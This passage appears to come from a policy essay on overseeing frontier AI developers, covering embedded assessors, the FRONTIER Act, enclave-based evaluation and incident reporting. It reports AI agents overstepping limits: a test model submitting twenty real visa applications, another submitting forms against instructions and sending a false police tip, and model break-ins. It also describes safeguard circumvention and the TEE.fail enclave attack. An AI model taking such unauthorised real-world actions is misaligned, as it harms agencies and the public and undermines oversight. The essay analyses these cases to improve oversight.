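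Banking also shows that giving supervisors access to data doesn't ensure they act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they found. Regulatory capture may be easier to limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, rotates its resident inspectors between plants, and an AI supervisor could do the same between companies.

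Private assessors have begun similar work without a law. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR would have much the same access as its own employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

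The AI assessors have less independence than bank examiners. Examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot redact what they tell their superiors or end the arrangement. The assessors work inside the AI companies because the companies agreed to it, and neither announcement provides for them to report to the government. METR now works inside two rival developers, so its staff might notice the same weakness at both. Confidentiality terms could stop them from telling anyone, unless the terms made an exception for warnings.

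### Licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would legally require private assessment. It would apply most strictly to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The assessors would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine models the developer uses internally as well as those it sells.

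The assessors would report at least every six months to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the report first. They would have to describe anything the developer withheld. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, they would have seven days to send a correction. If they found an imminent risk of catastrophe, they would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident.

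The under secretary and the attorney general could ask to see the unredacted report and the material behind it. Otherwise, most of the evidence would stay with the developer and the assessors, who would have to keep the reports and supporting material for at least five years. Officials would have access to the evidence without having to store it all. Neither Kupor's plan for auditors who report to company boards nor the current voluntary assessments guarantee that access.

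The developer would choose its own assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, and an assessor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the bill would protect assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

Developers would separately have to report critical safety incidents to the under secretary within 72 hours. The under secretary would have to restrict these reports to staff with a specific need to know. But state attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and if all fifty did, someone could steal or leak the reports from fifty more places. Sharing the reports would also let more offices catch the under secretary ignoring one. A better compromise might be to let the states read the reports on a federal system that records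 each visit.

The incident rules use the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach it. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Software can make some inspections less intrusive. In a privacy-preserving evaluation, a tester learns how a model performs without receiving the model, and the developer does not have to see the test questions. Both may want this, because the developer guards its model's weights and a tester such as a weapons laboratory may have questions that would help someone build a weapon.

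One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its owner normally cannot read.

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will run the test.
2. The hardware produces a signed record showing that it has loaded that program and nothing else.
3. Each side checks the record, then sends its material in encrypted form. The developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions.
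4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed to release, such as a score.

CAISI is working on secure evaluations with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for analysing data its owner will not hand over. OpenMined earlier tested an enclave with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of a frontier one. The test showed that the steps could work together, but a frontier model is much larger and runs across many chips. Related software lets an official send a question to a company's database and receive only an approved total, which would suit usage figures.

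Testing a model in an enclave cannot show that the company uses that same model. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, but officials would still need to check it against the models in service. A fixed set of questions also reveals only what the tester thought to ask about. The government testers who found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards had hands-on access to those safeguards, and a system that releases only a score would hide the clues an attacker uses to choose the next attempt. Inspectors also cannot learn from a score whether staff ignored a warning.

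The hardware has its own weaknesses. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. Someone with such a key could forge the signed record in step 2. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer would have if it ran the test in its own building. For now, enclaves seem best suited to a developer and a tester who mostly trust each other but want to limit what they share.

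### Twenty visa applications

A small incident at Anthropic shows what these arrangements could have changed. One of the company's test models submitted a non-immigrant visa application through the State Department's public website in May 2026, and 19 more in August. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The applications were incomplete, as HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports, and the department processed none of them. A State Department official said the model had not hacked or compromised any of the department's systems.

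Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the department, partly because the organisations involved asked for anonymity. But Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* apparently describes the same case. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, and the model then submitted the real form.

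The table below assumes that Anthropic reports as soon as it notices, and that the entry point and the coordinator forward reports within a day.

| Arrangement | Who learns of it, and how soon | Who could connect it with similar events | Who could misuse the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | State Department and the Super Intelligence Force, one to two and a half weeks after Anthropic noticed | Anthropic, and the Force once Anthropic had briefed it | Any official who received the briefing |
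| Single entry point | State Department, CAISI and the NSA, within a day | CAISI and the NSA, each from its own files | Staff at all three agencies |
| Central database | Database staff at once; the State Department only if it searches or receives an alert | Any approved user who looks | Any approved user, though a log would record the search |
| Coordinator | Coordinator at once; the State Department and the group on loss of control within a day | Coordinator's analysts, across all developers | A small central staff and the agencies they choose |
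| Inspection | Inspector, perhaps before Anthropic notices; the State Department once someone tells it | Inspector, but mainly within one company | Inspector, or a company that presses for a softer report |

Faster forwarding would have saved at most two and a half weeks. More than four months had already passed between the first application and Anthropic's call to the State Department. The department had the applications all along but apparently did not know that an AI model had written them.

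Inspection might have shortened that delay, and Anthropic's other incidents give some evidence for this. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched for break-ins in July and found three, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the gap in August because they were assembling material to share with METR, an outside organization, and they then found a fourth case.

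Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September, the company reported that it had found no other incident of similar or worse severity. The visa applications came to light later that month. They may have been outside the search or classed as minor. Either way, an inspector reading samples could not find 20 forms in a collection of that size. Inspectors would need the right to run their own searches, such as for any visit to a government website.

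The visa case resembled others. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected a confirmation page to follow. The same model sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic could see that its models sometimes submitted real forms during practice tasks, but the State Department and the police each saw only their own case. A coordinator could have asked other developers whether their agents did the same, and warned agencies that run public forms.

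The early-warning proposal as written would not have covered the event, because filling in a form is not a dangerous capability. The FRONTIER Act might have, because its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a model and, unlike California's law, does not require that anyone be hurt. The bill does not define the phrase, so Anthropic could have argued that a model that filed the wrong form was still under control. Coverage would also have depended on whether the model's training had passed the bill's threshold. If the bill had applied, Anthropic would have had to report by 3 October at the latest, five days before it told the State Department.

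The government's response also showed a risk that developers will be discouraged from reporting. On the day Anthropic contacted it, the Super Intelligence Force called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The Force had good reason to want prompt notice, and the State Department might have spent time on false applications. But the known facts suggest that a model mistook a real form for a practice one. Developers now know that they may be accused of fraud if they report a minor event. The Force declared reporting "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues note, set out no penalties, so developers have no clear penalty to fear if they don't report.

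### Rules for any arrangement

Access logs would have to cover every copy of the data. They should record who opened each report and why, and someone outside the user's office should check them. Edwards was an insider, so a password alone would not have stopped her, but an alert when one person opens an unusual number of files might have. Bulk downloads weaken this protection because the central log cannot show what agencies do with their copies. Since there are few AI reports, there is little need to allow bulk downloads of them.

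Restrictions on how a report may be used need to apply to every agency that receives it, so that a promise CAISI makes about a near miss also binds the Pentagon if it receives a copy. The FRONTIER Act limits who at Commerce may read incident reports, but its reporting section does not limit what officials may use them for. An official allowed to read a report could therefore still use a developer's candid account of a failure in a contract dispute.

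Deadlines should bind officials as well as developers. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but its reporting section does not require the under secretary to send the report to CISA, the NSA or an agency whose website a model misused. A state attorney general could opt in to receive a report on the visa applications, while the State Department would get it only if someone at Commerce chose to share it. A 24-hour forwarding deadline, like CIRCIA's, would fix this, though urgent cases might need a one-hour deadline.

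Outside reviewers should be able to see whether anyone uses the data. GAO could question the value of FinCEN's reports because it could survey investigators and examine records of their searches. For AI, reviewers could count how many reports an analyst read within a day, how many led to a warning, and how many similar incidents analysts failed to connect. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on the market for private assessors, including how independent they are of the industry. Congress could add a yearly check on what the under secretary does with the reports.
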